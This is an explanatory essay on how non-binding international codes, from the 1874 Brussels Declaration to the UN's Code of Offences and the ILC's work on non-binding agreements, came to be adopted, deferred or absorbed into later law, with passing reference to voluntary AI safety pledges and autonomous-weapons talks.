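# How non-binding international codes survive, stall or are deferred, and what this says about voluntary AI safety codes

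## What a non-binding code is and how a draft reaches a decision

A non-binding code of conduct is a written set of rules that its supporters say they will follow, although no law obliges them to and nobody has the power to punish them if they don't. Governments and international bodies have drafted such codes since the nineteenth century, on subjects including the conduct of armies, the sale of infant formula and the launching of missiles. In 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence began to sign similar pledges. Some drafters chose a code when they could have written a treaty, while others turned to a code after trying and failing to get a treaty.

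### Conventions, declarations and codes

A convention is a treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that ratify it, meaning their governments formally consent to it. When a diplomatic conference (a meeting of state representatives empowered to negotiate and adopt a treaty) adopts a convention, it only fixes the wording. A state that then signs the convention must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. The state has to carry out the rules only once it has ratified the convention and enough states have consented for it to enter into force.

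A declaration is a statement of principles, often made by the United Nations General Assembly in a resolution. Each member state has one vote, and the Assembly's resolutions to states are generally recommendations. A declared principle can still bind states without a treaty, as customary international law, if they follow it in practice and accept it as law. A code usually gives more detail about who should do what. But neither title determines whether a text is legally binding. Much of the International Maritime Organization's code on ship and port security, for example, is mandatory under a treaty on safety at sea.

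How much support a resolution gives a code depends largely on its verb. An assembly that adopts a code makes the text its own recommendation, and the governments that voted for it have publicly said that the rules are right. Critics can hold them to that, though courts generally can't. States that endorse a text approve rules that somebody else wrote, without having negotiated the wording. Taking note of a text doesn't commit a state to anything. In August 2001 the President of the UN General Assembly proposed a one-sentence text, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), which describes them as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly adopted it on 7 September.

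### From the Commission to the General Assembly

Many drafts of international law start in the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of 34 jurists whom governments nominate and the General Assembly elects for five-year terms. They work part-time and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their states, as the former British member Michael Wood explains in *Statute of the International Law Commission*, a 2008 introductory note. So when the Commission finishes a draft, no state has yet agreed to it.

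For each topic, the Commission appoints one member as special rapporteur, who studies the field and proposes a text. Governments supply laws, court decisions and diplomatic papers. The members debate the proposals, and a drafting committee settles the wording. The Commission adopts a provisional version on "first reading" and sends it to governments for comment. It then revises the text and adopts the final version on second reading, with a commentary that sets out precedents and disagreements. The founders had planned separate procedures for codification (writing down rules that states already follow) and progressive development (drafting new ones). According to Wood, this distinction proved unworkable almost at once because most topics involve some of each, and the Commission merged the two procedures.

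The final draft goes to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions and is open to all member states. The committee debates the draft and proposes a resolution, which the Assembly usually passes unchanged. The International Law Commission's *Relationship with Governments* says that governments sometimes decide whether work on a topic begins and always decide its outcome. They rarely change the wording before treaty negotiations start. They can convene a diplomatic conference to negotiate a treaty, negotiate it in the Sixth Committee instead (as they have done four times), send the draft back, reject it, or postpone the decision to another year. The Commission once listed ten drafts that still awaited a final decision, including its 2001 articles on State responsibility, which set out when a state must answer for a breach of international law.

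The Commission sends advice along with the draft. Under article 23 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission* (1947), it may recommend that the Assembly:

- take no action, the report having already been published;
- take note of the report, or adopt it, by resolution;
- recommend the draft to member states with a view to a convention;
- call a conference to conclude a convention.

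Even the first option leaves a published draft that judges and government lawyers can cite. The second option groups together two acts that the Assembly's 2001 decision treats as very different.

These options reflect an argument from 1947. Sean Murphy (2012) recounts in *Codification, Progressive Development, or Scholarly Analysis?* that most of the drafters, led by the British delegate J. L. Brierly, wanted jurists to restate the existing law and rely on the restatement's merits to persuade people. A minority under the Soviet delegate Vladimir Koretsky wanted every project to end in a treaty. The UN Secretariat had warned that if governments met to codify old rules in a treaty and failed to agree, people would start to doubt rules that everyone had accepted until then, which could leave the law weaker than before.

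For its first few decades the Commission often recommended a conference all the same, and these conferences produced conventions on the law of the sea (1958), diplomatic relations (1961) and the law of treaties (1969). It has since grown more cautious. In 1989 it recommended a conference on the status of diplomatic couriers and their bags, but six years later the Assembly only drew states' attention to the draft and did not call a conference. Murphy points out that such a refusal may imply that the Commission got the law wrong. Conferences are also expensive, and few states had joined some of the earlier conventions. So in 2001 the Commission asked the Assembly only to take note of the articles on State responsibility, and perhaps to consider a convention later.

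The members decided this narrowly, and the choice drew criticism. The legal scholar David Caron worried that the Commission was straining its authority to declare the law, because several of the articles went beyond settled practice. Murphy similarly argues that jurists come close to legislating when they mix old rules with new ones and expect everyone to treat the result as law without any further act by states. That objection seems right in principle, but it doesn't show that a conference would have done better, and the Secretariat's 1947 warning is a reason to think a conference might have done worse.

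More recently the Commission has turned to "conclusions", "guidelines" and "principles" that it never meant to become treaties. The Sixth Committee has asked it to explain why it chooses a non-binding form and how guidelines are meant to differ from principles.

### Telling a non-binding text from a treaty

One of these newer projects deals with non-binding texts themselves. The Commission took up "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023, with the French jurist Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. Progress has been slow, partly because a UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session and the Commission could not debate his second report in plenary (International Law Commission, 2025). In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions.

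They cover written agreements between states, between international organizations, or between the two, that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects. For example, a non-binding agreement may help a court interpret a treaty. The topic excludes private companies, so it also excludes the pledges that AI developers have signed.

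Whether a text is binding depends on what its participants intended, judged case by case, and its label alone does not settle the question. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, the drafting committee's chair, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), cited the dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty. A clause stating that the text is not binding is much stronger evidence of intent. Forteau had proposed calling such a clause "sufficient" to show that intention. The Commission settled on "normally sufficient" because other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, may indicate the opposite. Members disagreed over whether the clause should create a presumption.

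Some texts combine binding and non-binding provisions. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Anastasiia Santalova, 2026) reports an example from the debate, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct on maritime crime off West and Central Africa, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. Forteau had written that a single binding provision makes the whole text a treaty, but he now plans to treat such cases as exceptions in the commentary.

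The five conclusions remain provisional. In 2027, Forteau is to propose a list of indicators for texts that do not state their own status, along with conclusions on the legal implications of non-binding agreements, a subject on which members are more divided. The International Law Commission adopted its 2026 report on 30 July, and the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee scheduled four meetings on the Commission's work from 26 to 28 October, under *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

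### Why states choose soft law

Lawyers often call non-binding rules "soft law", in contrast to the "hard law" of treaties and courts. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) replaced this contrast with three dimensions. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind the parties. Precision is how exactly the rules define the conduct they require. Delegation is how far the parties let others interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules. Hard law is high on all three dimensions, and soft law is weaker on one or more of them.

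Non-binding rules can be quite precise, more so than those of many treaties. The World Health Organization's (WHO) 1981 code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes rules out advertising to the general public and free samples for mothers. In precision, it is fairly close to the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which defines the crimes it covers at length. The two differ more in obligation and delegation. The Rome Statute binds its parties, who gave a prosecutor and judges the power to try and imprison people. The World Health Assembly adopted the code as a recommendation, and the WHO secretariat gathers reports on how countries apply it.

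Abbott and Snidal give several reasons for choosing soft agreements. They are easier to negotiate, because governments argue less about wording that cannot be enforced against them in court. States also give up less sovereignty, since no outside body gains authority over their decisions. They can try out a rule before anyone knows how burdensome it will be or whether it will work. Soft agreements also allow compromise between governments that want different things or want to move at different speeds. But they are less credible than binding agreements because they are easier to abandon. States have most reason to choose a binding agreement when cheating would be profitable and hard to detect.

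Soft law may lead to a treaty, or it may be all that the parties ever want. It is hard to tell which at signing, and governments that want a treaty can sign the same text as governments that want nothing more than soft law.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches a code, and effect is the change in conduct that the code caused. Compliance can be high even when a code has little or no effect. In an invented example, twenty dairies on a river sign a code that limits each of them to 10 tonnes of waste a year. Eighteen already discharge 8 tonnes each, and the other two discharge 14 each. After signing, one of those two cuts its waste to 10 tonnes and the other continues as before. Compliance is now 95 per cent, but the river still receives 168 tonnes a year, down from 172. If the dairy that improved had already ordered its new filter before signing, the code had no effect.

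Now suppose the limit were 5 tonnes, ten of the eighteen cleaner dairies cut their waste from 8 tonnes to 5, and all the other dairies ignored the code. Compliance would fall to 50 per cent, and 30 tonnes less waste would reach the river.

*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, answers scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties without the threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little. Two of these scholars, Abram and Antonia Chayes, attributed breaches mainly to unclear rules and a lack of means, and so recommended help and reporting. Downs and his colleagues asked how "deep" the treaties were, meaning how far they required states to depart from what they would have done anyway. The deeper an agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the penalty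 needed to deter it. Governments that know they cannot punish each other will tend to sign shallow agreements and then comply with them. A good compliance record without enforcement is therefore what one would expect if the agreements required little.

A rule without penalties can still change a lot when the parties mainly need to do the same thing, as with radio frequencies, because nobody gains by deviating. The argument applies when a party loses money or advantage by keeping the rule and gains by breaking it.

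If the dairies that join a code were already clean, comparing them with those that stayed out will also make the code look more effective than it is. Researchers call this the selection problem, and it is difficult to remove. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions tended to keep to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference between these governments and others came from the kind of government that accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then reanalysed the data and defended the claim that accepting the rule had a real effect. A count of kept promises under a young voluntary code is very weak evidence of the code's effect, since researchers disagree even about a treaty with decades of statistics.

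### Survival, stalling, deferral and absorption

A code survives if people still cite it, revise it, report against it or copy it into law. Survival doesn't show that a code works, since companies can cite it for decades without changing their conduct. A negotiation stalls when it ends or goes dormant without an adopted text. States defer a draft when they leave the decision on a finished or nearly finished text to a later session or another body. A later treaty or law absorbs a code when it includes the code's content, whether or not the code itself remains in use. The same draft can have more than one of these outcomes. For example, the Commission finished its articles on the immunity of states from foreign courts in 1991, governments deferred the decision for years while they worked on the disputed points, and in 2004 the General Assembly adopted a convention based on the articles.

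The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, are a borderline case of deferral. On 21 November 2026 states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that they left a group of government experts to recommend whether it should be binding. The parties to the underlying weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The states have put off the choice of legal form before agreeing on a text, so this will be a full deferral only if they have a draft in 2028 and postpone the decision again.

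## Unratified codes of war and the first codification conferences, 1874 to 1930

In 1874, when governments first tried to write general rules for war on land, they already disagreed about legal form. Over the next half-century jurists and diplomats drafted three detailed codes of war that no state ratified. In 1930 a much larger conference tried to codify peacetime law and failed on two of its three subjects.

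### The Brussels Declaration and the Hague Regulations

In July 1874, delegates from fifteen European states met in Brussels to examine a draft agreement on the laws and customs of war. Tsar Alexander II of Russia had called the meeting, and the Russian jurist Friedrich Martens had prepared the draft. German troops had shot captured French irregulars as criminals during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, so the delegates had to decide which fighters should be treated as prisoners of war. Dowdeswell writes in *The Brussels Peace Conference of 1874* that the balance of power in Europe and a new ideal of what war should be were also at stake.

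The delegates adopted the draft with minor changes on 27 August. Some governments then refused to accept it as a binding convention, according to the note in *Brussels Declaration, 1874* on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. No state ratified it. Belgium, the Netherlands and other small states, which expected to be invaded, feared that the rules would give an occupying army a recognised right to govern while leaving civilians who fought back without protection.

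The Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists founded in 1873, began to study the Brussels text within months of the 1874 conference. It published its own code, the Oxford Manual, in 1880. UNIDIR's *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences* also traces this sequence. The jurists wrote in the manual's preface that a treaty might be premature and would be very hard to obtain. They instead offered governments a model for national laws and army instructions.

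In 1899 another tsar, Nicholas II, convened the first Hague Peace Conference. Its delegates attached regulations on land warfare to a binding convention and mentioned the Brussels conference in the preamble. They borrowed heavily from the Declaration, as a comparison with the English texts in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library and Legal Tools' *Project of an International Declaration concerning the Laws and Customs of War* shows.

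| Subject | Brussels Declaration, 1874 | Oxford Manual, 1880 | Hague Regulations, 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of injuring the enemy | Article 12: belligerents have no "unlimited power in the adoption of means" | Article 4: belligerents have no "unlimited liberty" as to means | Article 22: the right to adopt means "is not unlimited" |
| When an army occupies territory | Article 1: when the territory is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army" | Article 41: when the territory's own state has ceased to exercise authority there and only the invader can keep order | Article 42: when the territory is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army" |

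The Oxford Manual set a new test for occupation, but the delegates at The Hague went back to the Brussels test. They also kept the first items on the Brussels list of forbidden acts in their original order: poison, treacherous killing, killing an enemy who has surrendered, and declaring that no quarter will be given. The Oxford Manual's contribution is hard to judge, because the Russian government could have brought the Brussels text back without it.

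The quarrel over civilian resistance returned in 1899. Martens avoided it with a clause in the preamble saying that where the regulations had no rule, civilians and fighters would keep the protection of the law of nations, including "the laws of humanity". The small states could then accept the rest of the text without conceding the point that had divided them from the states with large armies in 1874.

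### The London Declaration of 1909

The law of naval war developed differently. In 1907 governments signed a convention to create an International Prize Court, which would hear appeals from national prize courts, the courts that decide whether a navy may keep a ship or cargo it has captured. Where no treaty settled a case, the new judges were to apply the generally recognised rules of international law, but the naval powers disagreed about what those rules were. Britain therefore invited the other leading naval powers to London to write them down. Ten powers took part and signed the resulting rules in February 1909. According to lagen.nu, most of these rules matched established practice and the decisions of national prize courts.

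The most sensitive rules concerned contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that a navy at war may seize from neutral ships. Under the Declaration a navy could seize arms bound for enemy territory. It could seize food and fuel only if they were going to the enemy's government or armed forces, and it could never treat raw cotton, rubber or metal ores as contraband.

Britain had reasons both to want and to fear these limits. It imported much of its food, so it gained from rules protecting neutral ships that carried grain. But it also had the largest navy and expected to blockade its enemies. Thomas McKinnon Wood, a junior foreign minister, argued for ratification in the House of Commons in June 1911. He warned that if Britain refused, other states might declare food absolute contraband and Britain would have to build more battleships, according to a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper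 (*Laws of Naval War*, Papers Past).

His opponents moved an amendment to delay the Naval Prize Bill until a commission of experts had reported (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 July 1911 vol 27 cc814-933*, 1911). They cited the hostility of commercial bodies and senior naval figures, and objected that ratification would bind Britain for at least twelve years. Hansard also records that when a peer asked for the Admiralty's views in March 1911, the government replied that publishing them would help a possible enemy.

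Britain needed the bill before it could join the prize court. On 10 July the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, promised in an exchange recorded in Hansard not to ratify the Declaration until the House of Lords had considered the bill. The Lords rejected it that December, and neither Britain nor any other signatory ratified the Declaration.

When war began in August 1914, the United States, then neutral, asked all the belligerents to follow the Declaration anyway. Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Britain and France adopted it "with certain modifications", partly so that the Allied navies would follow one procedure, according to a British statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*. Britain did this through Orders in Council (executive decrees) in August and October 1914. It modified the rules further in August 1915, when it declared raw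 cotton contraband, although the Declaration had exempted it.

*A treatise on the law of prize* describes how British judges then declined to enforce provisions of the Declaration that they considered contrary to international law. In the *Proton*, the Declaration would have required them to decide whether a ship was an enemy ship by its flag, while British and American courts had always considered other matters too, such as who owned it. In the *Hakan*, the Declaration was harsher on neutral shipowners than English law. These rulings led the government to withdraw the Orders, and by July 1916 it had abandoned the Declaration.

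Because no state had ratified the text, the government could adopt the parts it liked and later drop them by decree, and judges could put older law above it. Ratification might not have changed much. The rules would have bound the signatories only in a war where every belligerent was a party, and neither Serbia nor Belgium had signed. The Declaration was about as precise as a treaty can be, but the belligerents still abandoned it within two years, when following it would have weakened the blockade. That fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that unenforced rules do worst when a party gains a lot by breaking them.

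### The Hague air rules of 1923

Aircraft had bombed cities during the war, and no treaty dealt with air warfare in any detail. The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 referred the problem to a commission of jurists from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, under the American lawyer John Bassett Moore. The commission met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and wrote two sets of rules, one on radio in wartime and one on air warfare. The radio rules come first in the text in ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923).

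The air rules forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians. They allowed attacks only on these military objectives: troops, military works and depots, arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes. If an aircrew could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, it had to refrain from attacking.

The jurists had military advice. A letter in the US Department of State's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1923* shows that American army representatives had prepared a draft in November 1922 after talking to the State and Navy Departments. Officers also advised the delegations at The Hague. Even so, none of the six governments turned the rules into a treaty. The most likely reason is that nobody yet knew what bombers could do, and no general staff wanted to accept limits on them before finding out.

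Politicians and judges still used the rules' ideas. In June 1938, after the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities, the British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that international law forbade deliberate attacks on civilians, and that pilots must aim at identifiable military objectives and take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League of Nations Assembly adopted similar principles in a resolution that September. But these principles did not restrain governments in the Second World War, when both sides bombed whole cities.

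In 1963, the Tokyo District Court considered the draft air rules in the *Shimoda* case, in which survivors of the atomic bombings sued the Japanese state for compensation. The court accepted that the rules had never become a treaty, but it noted that jurists regarded them as authoritative and held that their ban on indiscriminate bombing was customary law. It found the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki illegal but dismissed the claims because the survivors had no right under international law to sue as individuals.

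In 1977 states put the ban on terrorising civilians and the restriction of attacks to military objectives into a treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The 1923 rules correspond largely to customary law, according to lagen.nu, and *Legal technologies* argues that their way of thinking about civilians and targets still appears in debates about airstrikes. Judged by how much they are cited and how much later law absorbed them, the rules are among the most successful drafts that governments declined to adopt, yet they survived for decades with little visible effect on conduct.

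### The Hague Codification Conference of 1930

The League of Nations also wanted to codify peacetime law, and it prepared for years. Experts picked subjects they thought ripe for agreement, governments answered questionnaires, and a committee turned the replies into "bases of discussion". Delegates from forty-seven governments then met in The Hague from 13 March to 12 April 1930 to negotiate on nationality, territorial waters and State responsibility, but they produced treaties only on nationality. Reeves, an American professor who judged the conference by its work on territorial waters, called it a failure that nobody could blame on a lack of preparation.

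The delegates who dealt with territorial waters agreed on a good deal. According to the League of Nations' *Report of the Second Commission (Territorial Sea)* (1930), they all accepted freedom of navigation, each coastal state's sovereignty over a belt of sea, and the right of foreign ships to pass through the belt peacefully. They could not agree on how wide it was. The preparatory committee had suggested a package:

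- a general limit of three nautical miles;
- a wider belt for certain named states;
- a further zone, up to twelve miles from the coast, in which a state could enforce its customs and health rules and protect its security.

States objected to each part. Those that wanted a wider belt denied that the law set a three-mile limit. They also rejected the offer of special treatment because it would make their claims look like a favour. Some supporters of the three-mile limit opposed any exceptions. Several governments expected the outer zone to eventually become full territorial sea.

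*End of the Old Order* (2025) recounts that Britain took the hardest line, insisting on a three-mile limit with no outer zone. British ships had already encountered such a zone during Prohibition, when the United States claimed a twelve-mile customs zone off its coast to catch smugglers.

The failure to agree on the width of territorial waters also held up rules that were not in dispute. One sub-committee had finished thirteen articles on the legal status of these waters, and a few delegations wanted to put them in a treaty at once. Most refused because they had accepted some of the articles as compromises, on the understanding that a deal on width would follow. Another suggestion was to sign the treaty but delay its entry into force until states had settled the width. In the end the delegates only attached the articles to the committee's report.

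### Did the failure cast doubt on settled rules?

In 1947 a UN committee of seventeen states met to decide how the new organisation should develop international law. According to the notes to the United Nations' *Documents on the Development and Codification of International Law* (1947), the committee based its discussion on a memorandum of 6 May, one of several papers the UN Secretariat had written for it. The memorandum included a cautious warning, quoted by Murphy, that a conference's failure to agree "for political reasons" would "seem to cast doubt" on certain accepted rules.

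Brierly, the British delegate, wrote more bluntly that a failure like that of 1930 does cast doubt on the binding force of accepted rules. His paper of 12 May was published in the United Nations' *Methods for Encouraging the Progressive Development of International Law* (1947). He argued that a state negotiating a treaty considers whether a rule suits its interests, whereas codifiers should establish only what the rule already is. He favoured restatements, to be drafted by a commission of perhaps seven independent lawyers, whom the judges of the International Court of Justice might nominate. Governments would wait to see how the published texts fared before deciding whether to go further.

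The idea was older than either paper. In a July 1931 reply printed in the League of Nations' *Progressive Codification of International Law* (1931), France had warned that an international court would find it harder to recognise a customary rule it might otherwise have accepted once governments had tried to write the rule down and raised doubts about it. The United States drew a milder lesson from the same conference and wanted to keep putting customary law into treaties, taking one or two less controversial subjects at a time.

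The warning only partly fits the 1930 conference, which mostly made an existing disagreement over the three-mile limit harder to ignore. The limit is the obvious candidate for a rule that the conference damaged. Britain had long treated it as law, and afterwards Britain's opponents could point to an official report in which delegates from across the world had declined to call it that. But the limit was never as settled as Britain claimed. Norway and Sweden had insisted on four miles at a fisheries conference in 1881, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, and they stayed out of the treaty that followed.

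Later events are also hard to attribute to the conference. Sellars's *Many a Slip* describes how UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 also failed to settle the width. States agreed on a maximum of twelve miles only in 1982. By then they were competing for offshore oil and fish, and dozens of newly independent countries had joined the argument. States would probably have abandoned the three-mile limit even without the Hague conference.

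The rules that everyone accepted in 1930 survived. The International Law Commission notes that the thirteen articles later gained influence to the extent that governments accepted them as a statement of existing law. In 1958 states wrote the right of innocent passage into a convention. The delegates may have helped by refusing to rule on what the existing law was, since a failed vote on whether three miles was already the law would have weakened that limit more than not voting did.

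The 1930 case supports a narrower warning than Britain's. A failed conference can weaken a rule that some states have only assumed the others accept, but it seems to do much less harm to rules that the delegates openly affirm. Britain also had a stake in the argument, since it had the most to lose from a count of the states that supported the three-mile limit. Governments still use Britain's broader argument when they oppose turning the Commission's articles on State responsibility into a treaty, because they fear reopening rules that courts already apply.

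## Postponed codes and early declarations at the United Nations, 1947 to 1998

On 21 November 1947 the General Assembly created the International Law Commission and told it to draft a code of crimes against world peace. Another UN body was already drafting a bill of human rights. Governments put off the binding text in both cases. They adopted a declaration of human rights first and took another 18 years to agree on the treaties. They postponed the code of crimes until they had a definition of aggression, which they adopted in 1974.

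### The Universal Declaration and the covenants

The UN Charter of 1945 commits member states to promoting human rights but does not list them, according to Columbia University's *Drafting History*. In 1947 the Commission on Human Rights, a body of 18 governments, began to write a list and disagreed about its form. Britain wanted a convention and had brought a draft, while the United States and the Soviet Union preferred a declaration. According to the UN Library Geneva, supporters of a convention accepted that the Assembly could also issue a wider, more general declaration. The drafters therefore prepared both. That December the Commission planned a bill of rights in three parts: a declaration, a convention (which it renamed a covenant) and measures to put the rights into effect.

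Belgium proposed working on the declaration, the covenant and the measures to implement them at the same time. A meeting record of the UN Commission on Human Rights shows that the plan's supporters expected to have all three drafts by the end of the session. By June 1948 the Commission had had time to revise only the declaration, so it sent that to the General Assembly alone. The drafters had separated the declaration from the covenant because they disagreed about form, but the covenant fell behind mainly because they ran out of time.

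The draft declaration included a right to petition the United Nations, but that article was postponed. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights, asked whether the Commission could act on it before writing the covenant and deciding how to handle petitions. The General Assembly left the right out when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none with 8 abstentions. Roosevelt told the delegates that the declaration was not a treaty and created no legal obligations.

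Governments then disagreed over whether one covenant could cover both civil rights, such as a fair trial, and economic rights, such as social security. In December 1951 the United States argued for two, partly because the drafters had worded the economic rights more generally, according to the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly 6th session 3rd Committee 360th meeting Wednesday 5 December 1951* (1951). It insisted that the two covenants would be equally important and proposed drafting them at the same time. The Assembly agreed to two covenants in February 1952. The Commission on Human Rights finished its drafts in 1954, and an Assembly committee spent the next twelve years going through them article by article.

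The Assembly adopted both covenants on 16 December 1966. Each needed 35 ratifications, so the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights entered into force only on 3 January 1976, and the one on civil and political rights followed on 23 March. The Declaration was therefore the only general UN text on human rights in operation for 27 years.

By 1968 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had gained legal weight that Eleanor Roosevelt had said it did not have. Governments could treat it as an explanation of what the binding UN Charter meant by human rights. Western European states cited it in a 1950 convention that set up a human rights court. In its 1960 resolution on colonial independence, the General Assembly told all states to observe the declaration "faithfully and strictly". Many new states copied its articles into their constitutions. In 1968, delegates from 84 states at a conference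 in Tehran proclaimed that it "constitutes an obligation for the members of the international community".

A conference's proclamation does not create law, but judges were also starting to use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's detention of American hostages was incompatible with the principles of the UN Charter and the Declaration. The same year, a US appeals court cited the Declaration as evidence that customary law forbids torture. In 2004, however, the US Supreme Court said that the Declaration does not impose legal obligations of its own force. Lawyers usually hold that some of its rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, are now customary law and others are not.

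None of this shows how much governments changed their conduct. Many that praised the Declaration kept imprisoning their critics, and before 1976 there was no committee to examine their reports under the covenants. Still, the Declaration might have had a much worse start if its supporters had insisted on a treaty. The United States voted for the Declaration, but in 1953 its Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the Senate that the government would not join the covenants.

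### The arbitration treaty that became model rules

The International Law Commission's draft on arbitration never became a treaty. In arbitration, two states submit a dispute to judges they choose. A state that had promised to arbitrate could often escape by claiming that the promise did not cover the dispute, or by withdrawing its arbitrator. Georges Scelle, the French special rapporteur, tried to stop this. Under his draft, the International Court of Justice would decide whether the promise covered the dispute. Neither side could normally change the tribunal once it had formed, and if the states could not agree on the terms of the case, the tribunal would write them. In 1953 the Commission recommended a convention, according to the International Law Commission's *Arbitral procedure* (2023).

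Many governments disliked the draft. The UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee, 471st meeting* (1955) records Peru's complaint that it took control away from the parties and in places infringed their sovereignty. Israel saw no pressing need for a convention. Its delegate argued that governments that had stayed out of the existing arbitration treaties would hardly join a more demanding one, and that a conference might produce a weaker treaty that would do harm. France and five other states wanted a conference anyway, provided that 20 states agreed to take part. The French delegate also objected to returning a finished draft to independent experts in the hope that they would change it, but the Assembly returned it to them.

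In 1957 the International Law Commission had to choose between a convention and a set of model rules. It accepted that the draft asked for more than most governments would promise in advance, and thought a version they would ratify would need a different underlying concept. It therefore kept the substance of the draft but dropped the plan for a convention. The Soviet member, Grigory Tunkin, told the Commission that this went against the spirit of the General Assembly's request, since governments had found the content unacceptable and would now receive much the same content again.

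Tunkin was right about the request, but changing the form met the main objection. Two states could now write all or some of the rules into an agreement, and no other state had to accept them. In November 1958 the Assembly took note of the Commission's chapter on the Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure and brought the articles to governments' attention "for their consideration and use". It also asked governments to report on their experience so that it could review the matter later.

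### The Code of Offences and its long wait

The code of crimes had a harder subject. US President Harry Truman called for it in 1946, after the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war and of other crimes. The Assembly wanted a text that would apply the principles of that judgment to everyone. Under the rapporteur Jean Spiropoulos, the Commission restricted its Draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind to crimes with a political element that threatened international peace, leaving out piracy, slavery and drug trafficking. Only individuals could be guilty under it. The Commission did not propose an international court, and thought national courts might apply the Code until one existed.

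In *The Draft Code of Offences Against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1981), Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor who campaigned for the Code, counts 13 categories of crime in the 1954 version. Several were forms of aggression, roughly the unlawful use of force by one state against another, which the Assembly had been trying separately to define. In December 1952 it asked for a study of the problems of putting a definition into the Code, a request the Pakistani delegate Zulfikar Ali Bhutto later quoted in his *Address to the Sixth Committee of the United Nations General Assembly* (1957). Two years after the request, the Assembly formally postponed the Code.

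The International Law Commission's *Draft code of crimes against the peace and security of mankind* (2015) covers the main steps, and the UN Secretary-General's *Draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1957) adds detail on the early postponements.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 1947 | The Assembly asks for a draft code in resolution 177 (II). |
| 1951 | The Commission submits a draft. The Assembly postpones it because governments have only just received it. |
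| 1952 | The Assembly leaves the Code off its agenda while the Commission continues its work. |
| 4 December 1954 | With a revised draft before it, the Assembly decides in resolution 897 (IX) to wait for a special committee's report on aggression. |
| 15 November 1956 | The Assembly postpones the question for a year because the special committee has only just met. |
| 11 December 1957 | In resolution 1186 (XII) the Assembly defers the Code until it takes up aggression again. |
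| 1968 | The Assembly decides not to take up the Code. |
| 14 December 1974 | The Assembly adopts a definition of aggression by consensus. |
| 1978 and 1980 | The Assembly asks governments for comments on the Code. |
| 10 December 1981 | The Assembly asks the Commission to resume work. |
| 5 July 1996 | The Commission adopts a final code with a shorter list of crimes. |
| 17 July 1998 | States adopt the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. |

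The 1957 decision was stricter than the table shows. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the Sixth Committee* (1957) shows that the Assembly set three conditions within two weeks. It would return to the definition of aggression only when a committee of member states advised that the time was right, and not before 1959. It would not consider the Code until then. It would not consider an international criminal court, for which another committee had already drafted a statute, until it took up both aggression and the Code again. The committee advising on timing met at intervals over the next decade and never found the time suitable.

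### The argument over aggression in 1957

The Dutch delegate, Bert Röling, tried to separate the code from the definition of aggression. Röling, who had been a judge at the Tokyo war crimes trial, told the Sixth Committee on 2 December that the tribunals had managed without a definition. They had argued at length about whether aggressive war was a crime, but had treated whether a particular war was aggressive as a question of fact. He added that national criminal laws also used undefined terms such as "indecency". If governments still wanted a definition, he said, it would be fairly easy to write one inside a strictly legal code, away from politics. His speech is in the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee 544th meeting* (1957).

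Röling also wanted a shorter code, because making an act an international crime gave individuals a duty to disobey orders to commit it. He accepted such a duty only for military aggression, violations of the laws of war, and genocide and crimes against humanity. He proposed that the Assembly restate existing law on these crimes in a resolution and leave new crimes to a treaty. A small working group could start by sorting out where the judgments disagreed.

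The Peruvian delegate replied that international law had to set out the elements of each offence clearly, or political considerations could frustrate the Code at any time. The Philippine delegate said a code that did not define its most serious crime would be useless, and proposed waiting until the Assembly reconsidered aggression. The United States wanted any such motion voted on before the Dutch plan, which it feared would open a debate on substance. Romania questioned whether the link existed.

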